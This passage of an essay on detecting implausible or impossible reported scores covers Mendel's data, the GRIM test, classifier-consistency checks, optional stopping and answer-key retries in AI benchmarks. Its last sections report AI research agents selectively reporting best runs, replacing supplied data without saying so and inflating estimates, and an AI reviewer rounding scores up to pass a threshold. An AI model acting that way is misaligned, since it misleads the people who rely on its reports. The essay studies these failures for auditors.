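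Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics who accepted Mendel's theory, added up the whole set in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936).

| Experiments | Degrees of freedom | Chi-square | Chance of a fit at least this close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 | 5% |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 | 26% |
| Two traits together | 8 | 2.81 | 6% |
| Make-up of egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.67 | 0.13% |
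| Three traits together | 26 | 15.32 | 5% |
| Single plants given as examples | 20 | 12.49 | 10% |
| All | 84 | 41.61 | 0.007% |

Most of the groups are unremarkable on their own, but their chi-square values total 41.6, when chance should give about 84 with a standard deviation of 13. Fisher calculated the probability of a fit this close as 7 in 100,000. *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* (Pires and Branco, 2010) reports the same total but a smaller probability: 3 in 100,000 from the chi-square distribution and 2 in 100,000 from a million simulated repetitions of the experiments.

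Fisher reasoned that invented data tend to fit too well because most people underestimate how often chance produces large deviations. He concluded that someone had falsified the data from most of Mendel's experiments, and suggested that it was an assistant "who knew too well what was expected".

### Agreement with a wrong prediction

Fisher's other argument is closer to the problem with AI scores. Mendel needed to tell which of his plants would breed true and which were hybrids, though they looked alike. He grew ten offspring from each plant and classed the parent as true-breeding if all ten showed the dominant form of the trait. He expected to class one plant in three this way, or 200 out of 600.

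Each offspring of a hybrid has a 75 percent chance of showing the dominant form, so all ten will show it 5.6 percent of the time, and Mendel would then misclassify the parent as true-breeding. The expected number of plants in the true-breeding class was therefore 222.5, but Mendel reported 201.

The three-trait experiment had the same peculiarity. Fisher calculated that, for both sets of data together, chance would bring the counts so far towards Mendel's figure only once in 444 trials. Good luck or careful counting should have brought Mendel close to 222.5, so a count close to the 200 he expected suggests that something connected with his expectation affected the result.

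An auditor of AI results can sometimes use the same argument. If a forecast is based on a mistake, such as ignoring errors in the answer key, a score that matches it needs more explanation than one that matches a sound forecast.

### Innocent explanations for Mendel's data

The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon noticed the close fit before Fisher did. According to Radick (2022), in *Mendel the fraud?*, Weldon worked out the odds in 1901 and wondered privately whether Mendel was a liar. The matter became a public controversy only in the 1960s. Radick describes the present consensus as much the same as the early view, that the data are improbably good but this alone is not evidence of fraud.

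The test can show only that at least one of its assumptions is false. It assumes that every count is independent, that the counting was neutral, and that Mendel published his experiments without regard to how they turned out. Most of the replies reject one of these assumptions.

Pires and Branco reject the last. They suppose that Mendel repeated an experiment whenever its result fit worse than four-fifths of the results chance would produce, and published the better of the two. Under this rule, a total as low as his would occur about one time in three. Modest repetition, with no false counts, could therefore explain a total that would otherwise have odds of 2 in 100,000.

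However, they chose the figure of one fifth to suit Mendel's data, so some of the agreement is built in. Mendel's paper gives the idea mixed support. He mentions further experiments without giving their numbers, but in the one case where he says he repeated an experiment because it fitted badly, he published both results.

Others think that Mendel or his helpers made biased judgements about doubtful seeds and plants. *Mendel* (Sussmilch, Ross and Reid, 2022) describes how the pea geneticist Norman Weeden compared this idea with three alternatives. Weeden ruled out some peculiarity of pea reproduction, because other researchers' peas showed the normal amount of scatter. He thought that the experiments Mendel left out were too few to account for the fit. He favoured both remaining explanations, biased judgement and falsification by an assistant. He found that the fit was closest for the traits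 that are hardest to classify, which supports biased judgement. Fisher had considered biased judgement too, but thought it could not explain the fit in experiments where Mendel classified whole plants.

AI evaluations also include ambiguous cases. A person grading free-form answers who knows the forecast may mark borderline answers correct until the score approaches the forecast, and then become stricter.

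Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, deny that there is anything to explain. They argue that the tests of stem length and pod shape may have used the same plants, in which case Fisher should not have treated them as independent. This is plausible, but the two tests contribute only 1.28 and 0.85 to the chi-squared total, and leaving out either one still gives less than 41 on 83 degrees of freedom. Mendel would have had to reuse plants much more widely to change the result.

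Ellis and colleagues also point out that earlier analysts left out four plants with lopsided seed counts that Mendel mentioned. One had 43 round seeds and 2 wrinkled ones. When they add these plants to a version of the data with a total of 48.9, the total rises to between 86 and 91 on 88 degrees of freedom, which is very close to what chance should give.

But the four plants supply about 41 of those points, and Mendel had chosen them as the extremes among some 500 plants. Adding hand-picked extremes to a series that fits too closely raises the total without making the rest of the series any less strange. Ellis and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that Mendel's other example plants were not a random selection either. That is fair, but Fisher's total without any example plants is 29.1 on 64 degrees of freedom, and Pires and Branco put the chance of a total that low at about 5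 in 100,000.

The total of 48.9 comes from the statistician A. W. F. Edwards, who corrected some of the expected ratios to account for plants Mendel had misclassified. Even with this correction, chance would produce a total that low slightly less than once in a thousand tries. Edwards compared Mendel to a gambler whose luck people applaud for a day but start to suspect when it returns every day.

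The dispute is still open, and even the expected ratios may need revision. *Mendel elucidated* (Weeden, 2025) reports newer work in which Feng and colleagues found that one of Mendel's factors does not give a 3:1 ratio. If this was also true of Mendel's own plants, his close fit to 3:1 for that trait would be another case of data matching a wrong prediction.

I think selection and biased judgement together are enough to explain the data, and both are common among honest people. Mendel's laws were right in any case. Similarly, an AI model may be as capable as its developer says even if the reported scores are too close to the forecasts.

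### Eight scores close to forecast

A hypothetical report gives a new model's scores on eight benchmarks, together with the developer's forecasts. Every score is within a tenth of a standard error of its forecast. On a 500-item benchmark with a score near 80 percent, a tenth of a standard error is about 0.18 percentage points, or less than one item.

A single score has an 8 percent chance of coming that close, even if the forecast is exactly right. If the eight errors are independent, the chance that all eight scores do is 0.08 to the eighth power, or about one in 600 million. In the chi-square test, each square is at most 0.01, so the total is at most 0.08 on 8 degrees of freedom. A total that low would occur by chance about once in ten million reports. This probability is higher because it also covers reports in which one score is slightly further off and the others are closer. Errors in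 the forecasts would make both probabilities smaller.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal here. Run-to-run errors are nearly independent across eight benchmarks with different items, but not across eight measures calculated from the same set of answers, or between an average and the scores that went into it. If errors follow a bell curve, any correlation between them can only raise the chance that all eight are small. In the extreme case where all eight errors rise and fall together, the chance is 8 percent, the same as for a single score.

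The binomial standard error may also be the wrong measure of spread. If the developer based the forecasts on earlier runs of the same model with the same items, the relevant spread is the one between runs. If that spread is a tenth of the binomial standard error, all eight scores would fall within a tenth of a binomial standard error of their forecasts in about one in 21 honest reports. A developer might also have updated the forecasts after seeing early results, which is misleading only if the developer doesn't disclose it.

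Light selection of the kind that may explain Mendel's data would not be enough to explain these matches. A developer who ran every benchmark twice and kept the closer score would have only about one chance in three million of getting all eight so close. Repeating each benchmark until its score was that close would take 12 to 13 independent runs per benchmark on average, or about 100 in all. An auditor could check the logs for these repeated runs.

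## Whether the reported number is arithmetically possible

A granularity check tests whether a reported average can arise from whole-number counts on the stated number of items. On a benchmark of 198 questions, for example, no single run can score 80.0 percent, because that would require 158.4 correct answers. Unlike a judgment about whether a score is too close to its forecast, this check requires no assumptions about chance, independence or how often people tune their results.

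### The GRIM test

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, proposed the check for psychology, where participants often rate something on a whole-number scale such as 1 to 7. GRIM stands for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means. In one of their made-up examples, 52 people rate how far they believed a story about a dog eating someone's homework, and the paper reports a mean of 6.28. A reader can check this in four steps:

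1. Multiply the mean by the number of answers: 6.28 × 52 = 326.56.
2. Round to the nearest whole number, 327, which is the likeliest total of all the ratings.
3. Divide that total by the number of answers and round as the paper does: 327/52 = 6.29.
4. Compare the result with the reported mean. They differ, so the mean is impossible.

The neighbouring total, 326, gives 6.27, so no set of 52 whole-number ratings has a mean that rounds to 6.28. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) presents the same test as a range. A printed 6.28 stands for any value from 6.275 up to 6.285, so the total would have to be between 326.30 and 326.82, and there is no whole number in that range.

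The check works only when the gaps between possible averages are wider than the rounding step. With n whole-number answers the gap is 1/n, so a mean reported to two decimals always passes once n reaches 100. A percentage with one decimal is equivalent to a fraction with three, which raises the limit to about 1,000 answers. For example, 29.1 percent of 847 people is impossible, because 246 people make 29.0 percent and 247 make 29.2. On a 500-item benchmark, one run can never give a score with an odd last digit, such as 80.1 percent. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the check can't rule out any score on it, even one reported to two decimals.

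Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 articles from three leading psychology journals. Only 71 contained averages they could usefully check, and 36 of those had at least one that looked impossible. They requested the data for the 21 more serious cases, received enough to examine nine, and found reporting errors in all nine. The most common error was a wrong number of participants, either because researchers had excluded people without updating the count or because some participants had skipped a question. One author had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet. Brown and Heathers describe no invented data among the nine, but an author who had invented data would have had good reason not to reply.

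### Trying it on 198 questions

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. A model that gets 158 right scores 79.8 percent, and one more correct answer makes it 80.3, so a single run cannot score anything in between. But testers often average several runs, and then the possible scores depend on the total number of graded answers.

| Runs averaged | Graded answers | Nearest count up to 80% | Next count | Can the average be 80.0%? |
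|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 158 (79.798%) | 159 (80.303%) | No |
| 2 | 396 | 316 (79.798%) | 317 (80.051%) | No |
| 3 | 594 | 475 (79.966%) | 476 (80.135%) | Yes |
| 4 | 792 | 633 (79.924%) | 634 (80.051%) | No |
| 5 | 990 | 792 (80.000%) | 793 (80.101%) | Yes |

Averaging scores over several runs also weakens the check. There are 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0.0 to 100.0, and a single run of 198 questions can produce only 199 of them, so about four in five randomly mistyped scores would be impossible. That share falls to about one in five for an average of four runs, and to about one in a hundred for five.

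A reader could easily raise a false alarm over a score that is impossible in one run but possible as an average of several. The research group Epoch AI has compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its results for the same models. Google's 86.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro is possible in one run, since it equals 171 correct answers out of 198. The 71.1 percent for Qwen 3 and 48.6 percent for Mistral Large are impossible in one run, but both are possible as averages of four or five runs.

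The three highest scores on the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, are 96.3, 96.1 and 95.3 percent. All three are possible with three, four or five runs, but not with one or two. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, also from Artificial Analysis, has a table listing the number of questions and repeats, which a reader needs to check whether a score is possible. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September because the best models had saturated it, but many older scores remain to be checked.

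### Innocent causes of an impossible score

Several ordinary choices besides averaging can produce 80.0 percent on a 198-question benchmark.

| Cause | A way to get 80.0% | What the report needs to state |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged runs | 475 of 594 answers over three runs | Number of runs |
| Partial credit | 475 thirds of a point out of 594 | Marking scheme |
| Weighting | 95 of 120 in one category and 63 of 78 in another, weighted equally | Categories, their sizes and weights |
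| Dropped items | 156 of 195, with three questions left out | Number of items scored, and how missing answers count |
| Truncation | 634 of 792 over four runs, with 80.051 cut off at 80.0 | Rounding rule |

Dropped items are probably the hardest of these to spot from outside. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found only three whose stated number of questions matched the number released. CyberMetric's paper gives 10,000 questions, but the released file has 10,180. SecBench reports 47,910 but has published only 3,000. SECURE-CWET's file has one empty row, which the test software drops before scoring. On a test with a few hundred items, a single missing row is enough to make a correct score look impossible.

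Models also sometimes return nothing or stop halfway through an answer. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, treats such responses as missing instead of wrong. GPT 5.4 at its "X-High" effort setting failed like this 2.3 percent of the time, which pulled its plain average below that of the lower "High" setting. GIM's published score is an ability estimate from a statistical model that adjusts for each item's difficulty, not a share of items, so the granularity check does not apply to it.

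A reader would also need every component's size and weight to work out which totals are possible for a weighted average of different benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, for example, gives each of four categories a weight of 25 percent.

Partial credit has led to a mistaken accusation in psychology. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications* recounts a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each participant's attractiveness score as one whole-number rating and found several impossible averages. The experimenters replied that each score was itself the average of two or three ratings. The critic should have multiplied the number of participants by two or three, which makes some of those averages possible. Awarding half marks on a benchmark has the same effect as doubling the number of items.

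Whether a score is possible can depend on how many decimal places the report prints. On a 198-question test, "80%" may be anything from 79.5% to 80.5%, so both 158 and 159 correct answers fit. Neither fits "80.0%". A spreadsheet that hides final zeros can turn "80.0%" into "80%".

Someone may also average scores that are already rounded. Four runs with 158, 159, 158 and 159 correct answers have a true average of 80.051 percent, which rounds to 80.1. But the printed scores of 79.8, 80.3, 79.8 and 80.3 average exactly 80.05, and software that rounds halves to the nearest even digit will print 80.0.

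Reports often leave out the details that would resolve such cases. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi (2026) scored well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations, including the test software, the model's settings and the kinds of failure. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66.

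A reader who can guess the missing details can explain almost any number. Just assuming that the score is an average over five runs makes 99 percent of one-decimal scores possible. An innocent explanation therefore counts for little until the report or its author confirms it.

### Several scores from the same answers

A much stricter check is possible when a report gives several scores calculated from one set of answers. A binary classifier sorts items into two classes, such as harmful and harmless prompts. Its results depend on two unknown counts: the positive cases it labels correctly (true positives) and the negative cases it labels correctly (true negatives).

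Sensitivity is the share of positive cases labelled correctly, specificity is the same share for negative cases, and accuracy is the same share for all cases. The F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes how to check whether any whole-number counts of true positives and true negatives reproduce every reported score, within rounding. If no such pair exists, the scores cannot have come from the experiment as described. Fazekas and Kovács released the method as free software, and *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) illustrates it with a test set of 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. The reported accuracy is 0.8464, the sensitivity 0.81 and the F1 score 0.4894. These scores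 pass because 81 true positives and 850 true negatives give all three.

Now suppose the report gave an accuracy of 0.8473, which 932 correct answers out of 1,100 would produce. A sensitivity of 0.81 requires 81 true positives, which leaves 851 true negatives and gives an F1 score of 0.4909. Because this differs from the reported F1 score, the three reported scores cannot all be correct, even though each is possible on its own.

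The simplest search tries every pair of counts, here 101 × 1,001, or about 101,000 pairs. The interval version needs only 101 steps, one for each possible number of true positives. At each step, the software calculates the range of true negatives that each score allows. With 81 true positives, the original accuracy allows 849.93 to 850.15 true negatives, and the F1 score allows 849.91 to 850.05. Both ranges contain 850, so the scores are consistent. With the altered accuracy, the first range becomes 850.92 to 851.14, and the two no longer overlap. If the ranges don't overlap for any number of true positives, the reported scores are impossible. The ranges allow an error of one full unit in the last decimal place, so truncation cannot cause a false alarm. The method is fast enough for test sets with millions of cases.

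Results on small medical datasets are harder to check because researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into parts called folds and, for each fold, train the classifier on the others and test it on that one. If they add up the counts from all folds, a reader can check the totals as if they came from one test.

If researchers average the folds' scores instead, each fold has its own pair of unknown counts. Even five folds with about ten positive and ten negative cases each allow some ten billion combinations. Fazekas and Kovács use integer programming, a standard technique for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. It works for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the average of the last two, but not for F1, which is not linear in the counts. When a paper does not state how many positive cases were in each fold, the software tries every possible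 division, of which there are 673 for 30 positive and 300 negative cases in five folds.

A failed check proves that the reported scores and the described setup cannot both be right. Unlike the argument over Mendel's peas, which relies on tiny probabilities, Fazekas and Kovács's method assumes nothing about chance. If no possible counts give the reported scores, luck cannot explain them. The authors may have mistyped a score, or they may have reported the scores correctly and described the test set wrongly.

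### Medical papers that failed

The largest application is to software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Most researchers tested their software on the same 20 images, so their scores should have been comparable. The useful part of each photograph is a disc, surrounded by dark pixels that make up about 30 percent of the image and obviously contain no vessels. Some researchers scored only the disc, and others scored the whole rectangle. A program that labels 94 percent of the disc correctly can score 95.8 percent on the whole rectangle.

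*A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021), an earlier study by Kovács and Fazekas, tested the scores in 100 papers against both possibilities. Fazekas and Kovács later summarised the results: about 30 percent of the scores fitted neither, and the rest fitted only one. The papers usually did not state which region they had used, and most of them ranked methods by scores that were not directly comparable. When a score fitted only one region, Kovács and Fazekas could tell which region had been used, so they could correct the whole-image scores and rank the methods more fairly.

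A second group of papers claimed to predict premature birth from the womb's electrical signals. They used a public set of 300 recordings, 38 of them from women who gave birth early. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the methods of eleven studies whose results were suspiciously good. Seven of the studies had reported an AUC, the chance that a program ranks a random premature case above a random full-term one. Their values ran from 88.8 to 99.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

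The cause was data leakage, meaning that information from the test cases got into the training data. Because premature births were rare in the data, the researchers had generated artificial examples that closely resembled the real ones. This is legitimate if they first set the test cases aside and generate examples only from the training cases. Vandewiele and colleagues could come close to the published results only by generating the examples before splitting the data into training and test sets, which put near-copies of the same recordings in both. When they split the data first, the eleven methods had AUCs between about 47 and 62 percent. They also generated examples before splitting a dataset of random numbers with random labels, where there was nothing to learn, and got an AUC of 95 percent.

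Rebuilding eleven methods took a great deal of work, but Fazekas and Kovács showed that arithmetic could have exposed at least one of them. The paper describing that method reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733, averaged over five folds. The original recordings can be divided into five folds in 918 ways, and none can give these scores. The paper mentioned adding artificial premature cases to bring their number to 244, but did not make clear whether the artificial cases were also in the test folds. If they were, the scores are possible.

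This second result is weaker than the first. The 244 cases can be divided in 2.6 million ways, so finding a division that fits shows only that the mistake could explain the scores. Only the rebuilding showed how the mistake produces near-perfect results. The arithmetic also worked only because the artificial cases changed the size of the test set. If a language model has seen a benchmark's questions during training, its score is still a whole number of correct answers out of the usual total, so a granularity check cannot detect the problem.

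Fazekas and Kovács then looked at ten highly cited papers on recognising skin cancer from photographs. Three did not suit the test. Of the other seven, two passed, three had a few impossible sets of scores that may be typing errors, and two had more serious problems. One gave an accuracy higher than both its sensitivity and its specificity, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. The other stated that it used an unusual weighting, which explained its numbers, but researchers could not properly compare them with scores calculated in the usual way.

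### Language-model reports

Searches of preprints and the wider web turned up no study that applied the GRIM test or mlscorecheck to reports on language models in 2025 or 2026. The methods would suit some of these reports, such as those that give single-run scores on small benchmarks or the detection and false-alarm rates of a harmful-prompt filter. Many others give averages over several runs and leave out details, so there would be little to test.

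The nearest case is *The Metanym Game* (2026), in which a benchmark team checked its own work by recalculating twelve models' accuracies on 198 questions from the raw records. All twelve matched the published table. The team also regraded the answers under a stricter rule, accepting only those that ended with an explicit final choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.81 percent (160 correct) to 77.27 percent (153 correct). Both scores are arithmetically possible, so a granularity check could not show which grading rule the team had used.

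*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a related fault in a language model used as a reviewer. The model scored research packages on several qualities and then stated an overall mean. In 17 of 23 cases, it rounded that mean up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. The paper recommends leaving the final verdict to a fixed calculation. Anyone with the component scores can recalculate such a mean in seconds.

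### Lazzarini passes

Lazzarini printed his counts, so a reader can recalculate all twelve of his values for π. Eleven match the printed values exactly if he truncated the surplus decimals. A reader who assumed he rounded would find six of those eleven wrong, which would look like a serious problem. The twelfth value, 3.126 after 2,000 drops, is wrong for the 1,229 crossings in the table but correct for 1,230, so a slip of one is enough to explain it.

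The famous row passes under either rule. Its seventh decimal is wrong by the amount that a real count would produce. If Lazzarini had copied the true value, 3.1415926, the row would have failed, because no whole number of crossings in 3,408 drops gives that value.

Passing this check proves only that some whole-number count could have produced the figure. Anyone who invents a whole number of crossings and divides correctly will pass, and Lazzarini probably did that. A developer who runs a benchmark twenty times and publishes the best score will also pass, because each run ended in a whole number of correct answers.

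## Stopping, retrying and correcting until the figure looks right

Choosing when to stop counting can make a score misleading even if every count behind it is genuine. Suppose, for example, that someone tosses a fair coin until heads outnumber tails, writes down the share of heads, and starts a new round. If the first toss is heads, the round ends with a share of 1, and if the tosses go tails, heads, tails, heads, heads, it ends with a share of 3/5. Propp (2025), in *Estimating π with a Coin*, proves that the average of these shares approaches π/4, or about 0.785, instead of one half.

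A round can end only after an odd number of tosses, 2k + 1, of which k + 1 are heads. The number of sequences that first put heads ahead at that toss is a Catalan number, from a series that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. Each particular sequence of 2k + 1 tosses has a probability of 1/2²ᵏ⁺¹. Multiplying each possible share by the chance of ending on it, and adding up, gives

(1/2)(1) + (1/8)(2/3) + (1/16)(3/5) + (5/128)(4/7) + … = π/4

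The sum is half the series for arcsin(1), which equals π/2.

The coin is fair, but the average share of heads rises above one half because a round that starts with heads ends at once, while a round that starts with tails continues until heads take the lead. If the rule requires a lead of two heads instead of one, the average is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Pooling the tosses from all the rounds and calculating a single share removes the excess, because a few very long and nearly even rounds supply most of the tosses.

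A model with a 76 percent chance of answering each item correctly will score at least 80 percent on a full run of 500 items about one time in fifty. If its developer hopes for 80 percent, watches the running score from the hundredth item onwards and stops as soon as it is at least 80 percent, the chance of getting that score rises to about one in three.

A developer who stops like this once the score reaches 80 percent will stop at exactly 80 percent, on a number of items that is a multiple of five, unless the score was already high enough at the first check. If the model gains one point for each correct answer and loses four for each wrong one, a score of 80 percent corresponds to zero points. A model below 80 percent has a negative total, which can rise only one point at a time, so it must reach exactly zero before it can go higher. A report of 292 correct answers out of 365, on a benchmark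 of 500, would be odd for the same reason as Lazzarini's total after 16 checks. Readers should also check the number of repeated runs, and ask why if a developer averages seven on one benchmark and three on all the others.

### Stopping on precision

Ending a test early can be legitimate. A suite of 200 tasks, each with 1,000 items that the model attempts five times, needs a million answers from every model. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) describes his program optstop, which saves much of this work by stopping when an estimate is precise enough. The program comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

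The program calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the answers so far and some starting assumptions. The default probability is 97 percent. Sampling stops when

upper limit − lower limit < δ

where the tester chooses δ beforehand. With δ at 0.05, the estimate is precise to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. The program applies one such limit to repeated attempts at a single item and another to a whole group of items, such as one model's attempts at one task. If the interval would take too long to become that narrow, a fallback rule ends sampling once more data has almost stopped narrowing it.

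This rule doesn't depend on a forecast. For independent right-or-wrong answers, an interval of this width takes about 1,200 answers at a score of 80 percent, whether the developer hoped for 75 or 85. A score of 90 percent needs only about 680 answers and one of 50 percent about 1,900, so a lucky early streak can end the test a little sooner, before later answers fully offset it. This biases the result towards 0 or 100 percent, whichever is nearer, and a developer can't aim the bias at a chosen figure.

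Very low scores pose a different danger. A model with a 1 percent chance of completing a dangerous task has more than a one-in-three chance of failing 100 times in a row, and the estimate will look precise because all the answers agree. When the estimated success rate falls below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with δ. With δ at 0.05, the original interval has to be narrower than 0.01, so the evaluation runs longer and is more likely to record a rare success.

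Pilditch tested the program in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (right or wrong, marks on a scale, and continuous values) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items and ten attempts per item. He let every test run to the end while the program recorded where it would have stopped, so the full and shortened scores came from the same answers. Stopping early would have saved 57 to 97 percent of the attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

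These results are good, but they come from a single experimental design. In the three continuous settings, the program stopped after 54 to 142 attempts, so the shortened tests could not cover all 200 items. None of the nine settings had a success rate below 1 percent, so the safeguard for rare successes was never active, and Pilditch checked it separately. In simulations of right-or-wrong scoring, intervals that should have contained the true value 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time. An early stop can therefore closely match the full run's score and still give too narrow a margin of error.

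Pilditch defends early stopping with the stopping rule principle from Bayesian statistics. Under this principle, conclusions about a model's ability depend on the answers and the starting assumptions, not on why testing stopped. Someone with all 365 answers and reasonable assumptions about the model can therefore draw the same conclusion from 292 correct ones even if the developer stopped because the score had reached the target. But most reports give only the share of correct answers, which the coin's stopping rule distorts. The principle also assumes that the reader has all the data, so it doesn't apply if the developer discarded earlier attempts.

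An auditor of an adaptive test, one that adjusts its length to the results, should ask for the dated stopping rule and the settings, including the maximum number of attempts. The report should also name the rule that ended each test, because a test that ended on the fallback rule may never have reached the advertised precision. Item order also matters, because a test that stops early will give too high a score if the easy items come first. Inspect, the evaluation software that optstop works with, doesn't shuffle items unless the tester turns shuffling on. The best evidence is a full run on a few benchmarks with the early stopping point marked, as in Pilditch's own experiment.

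### Retrying with the answer key

In June 2023, the preprint *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* spread on Twitter with headlines like "GPT-4 scores 100% on MIT EECS Curriculum". EECS stands for electrical engineering and computer science, and GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model. The preprint used questions from MIT courses, and the perfect score was for a test set without image questions.

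Three final-year MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, soon published a rebuttal, *What follows is a critical analysis*. They found that much of the test set was contaminated, so the model was like a student who sees the answers just before the exam. They also objected that when GPT-4's answer did not match the key, the system kept prompting it in different ways until an answer matched.

Retrying like this can take almost any model to 100 percent. A model with a 60 percent chance of solving each question on each attempt will solve 99 percent of them within five attempts. Random guessing among four options will get 94 percent within ten. The final score then mostly measures how long the tester kept retrying.

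When GPT-4 had a single attempt and no worked examples, the preprint reported lower scores of 88 percent on all 3,825 question parts and 90 percent on those without images. Chowdhuri and colleagues repeated the single-attempt test and had graded 96 questions when they posted an update. About 58 percent of the answers were correct, 32 percent were wrong, and the rest were graded mostly correct or belonged to invalid questions. The standard error for 96 questions is about 5 points, so chance can't explain the gap between 58 and 88 percent. But the two figures cover different sets of questions, and the students warned that they had not finished checking their grades.

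On 24 June, three MIT professors published a statement about the preprint. The authors withdrew the preprint the same month, saying they had no permission to release the data, so the withdrawal didn't settle the dispute about the retries.

Retrying is legitimate when the person using the model could do the same. A programmer can ask for new code until it passes the tests, and a mathematician can ask for new proofs until a proof checker accepts one. But a student with an unsolved problem has no answer key. If evaluators use an answer key to decide when to stop, an honest report has to give both the success rate within a stated number of attempts and the success rate on first attempts.

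Small retries are harder to notice. Test software often repeats an item after a lost connection or an unreadable answer, and it usually counts an unreadable answer as wrong. If the tester repeats 12 such items out of 500 and the model gets half of them right, the score rises by 1.2 points. This may be a fair correction, but only if the tester decided which failures to repeat before seeing the effect on the score. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists retry policies, rules for reading answers, prompt wording and model version among the many choices open to a researcher. Trying another combination takes seconds and costs pennies. In one example, such choices alone could make language models appear strongly swayed by an irrelevant number, unaffected by it, or swayed in the opposite direction.

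### Selective reporting by AI research agents

AI agents now run experiments and write up the results, so the same program may both retry an experiment and report it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two such open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both run many experiments and use a language model to choose the most promising ones.

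Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a method on the training data, choose between versions with the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. To find out whether the systems used test scores to choose, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects with five candidate experiments each, ranked from best to worst on all three parts. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system chose ten times from the original and ten times from the reversed version of each project.

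| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original test scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

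A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same way both times, but The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the weakest candidate to choosing it about half the time. The experiment shows that test scores influence what these systems report. This happens because their design gives the model that chooses access to those scores, and it requires no intention to deceive. The reversed data are artificial, though, and a careful researcher who saw excellent validation scores next to terrible test scores would suspect a fault and investigate before choosing.

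In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave some of the test items wrong labels, so that even a perfect method could score only about 80 percent, or 70 percent in the noisier version. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent in three of its 20 projects and 97.48 percent in a fourth. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, but had not looked at the test answers. Its papers sometimes didn't mention the replacement. For an auditor, a score above a known ceiling is as useful a warning sign as a match with a wrong forecast.

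Luo and colleagues saw no sign that either system picked whichever of two equally valid measures made its results look better. Agent Laboratory mostly chose benchmarks by their order on the list, taking the first four in 82 percent of cases. The AI Scientist v2 did prefer easy benchmarks, but only when the prompt included the best earlier scores. The share of its choices from the easiest group then rose from 18 to 47 percent.

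Both systems used models that are now old, and newer agents have had mixed results. Asher and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents four published political science datasets in which the original researchers had found little or no effect. Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried one analysis after another and produced inflated estimates. The estimates were more inflated where the study design left more room for choice.

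Balani and Panda ran a related experiment in which a model could only interpret a fixed summary of results. They collected 480 responses under four kinds of instruction. When they asked the model to search hard for anything significant, it described a well-supported null result correctly in all 30 responses, though often in rosier language. Under the same instruction, when the study was too small to show anything, all 30 conclusions were wrong, mostly because the model expressed too much confidence that there was no effect. The pressure did not make the model invent a finding in this experiment. Asher and colleagues' agents could rerun the analysis, which may explain why their numbers changed.

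Knowing the published answer can also distort a replication. Alizadeh et al. (2026) asked the agents Claude Code and Codex to reproduce social science findings from the original data and code. Also giving them the original paper improved their performance slightly but introduced bias on tasks where reproduction was impossible.

The most direct account of selective reporting by recent agents concerns InnovationEval, a study by Epoch AI. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their working notes showed that they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed selection beyond what the task's rules allowed.

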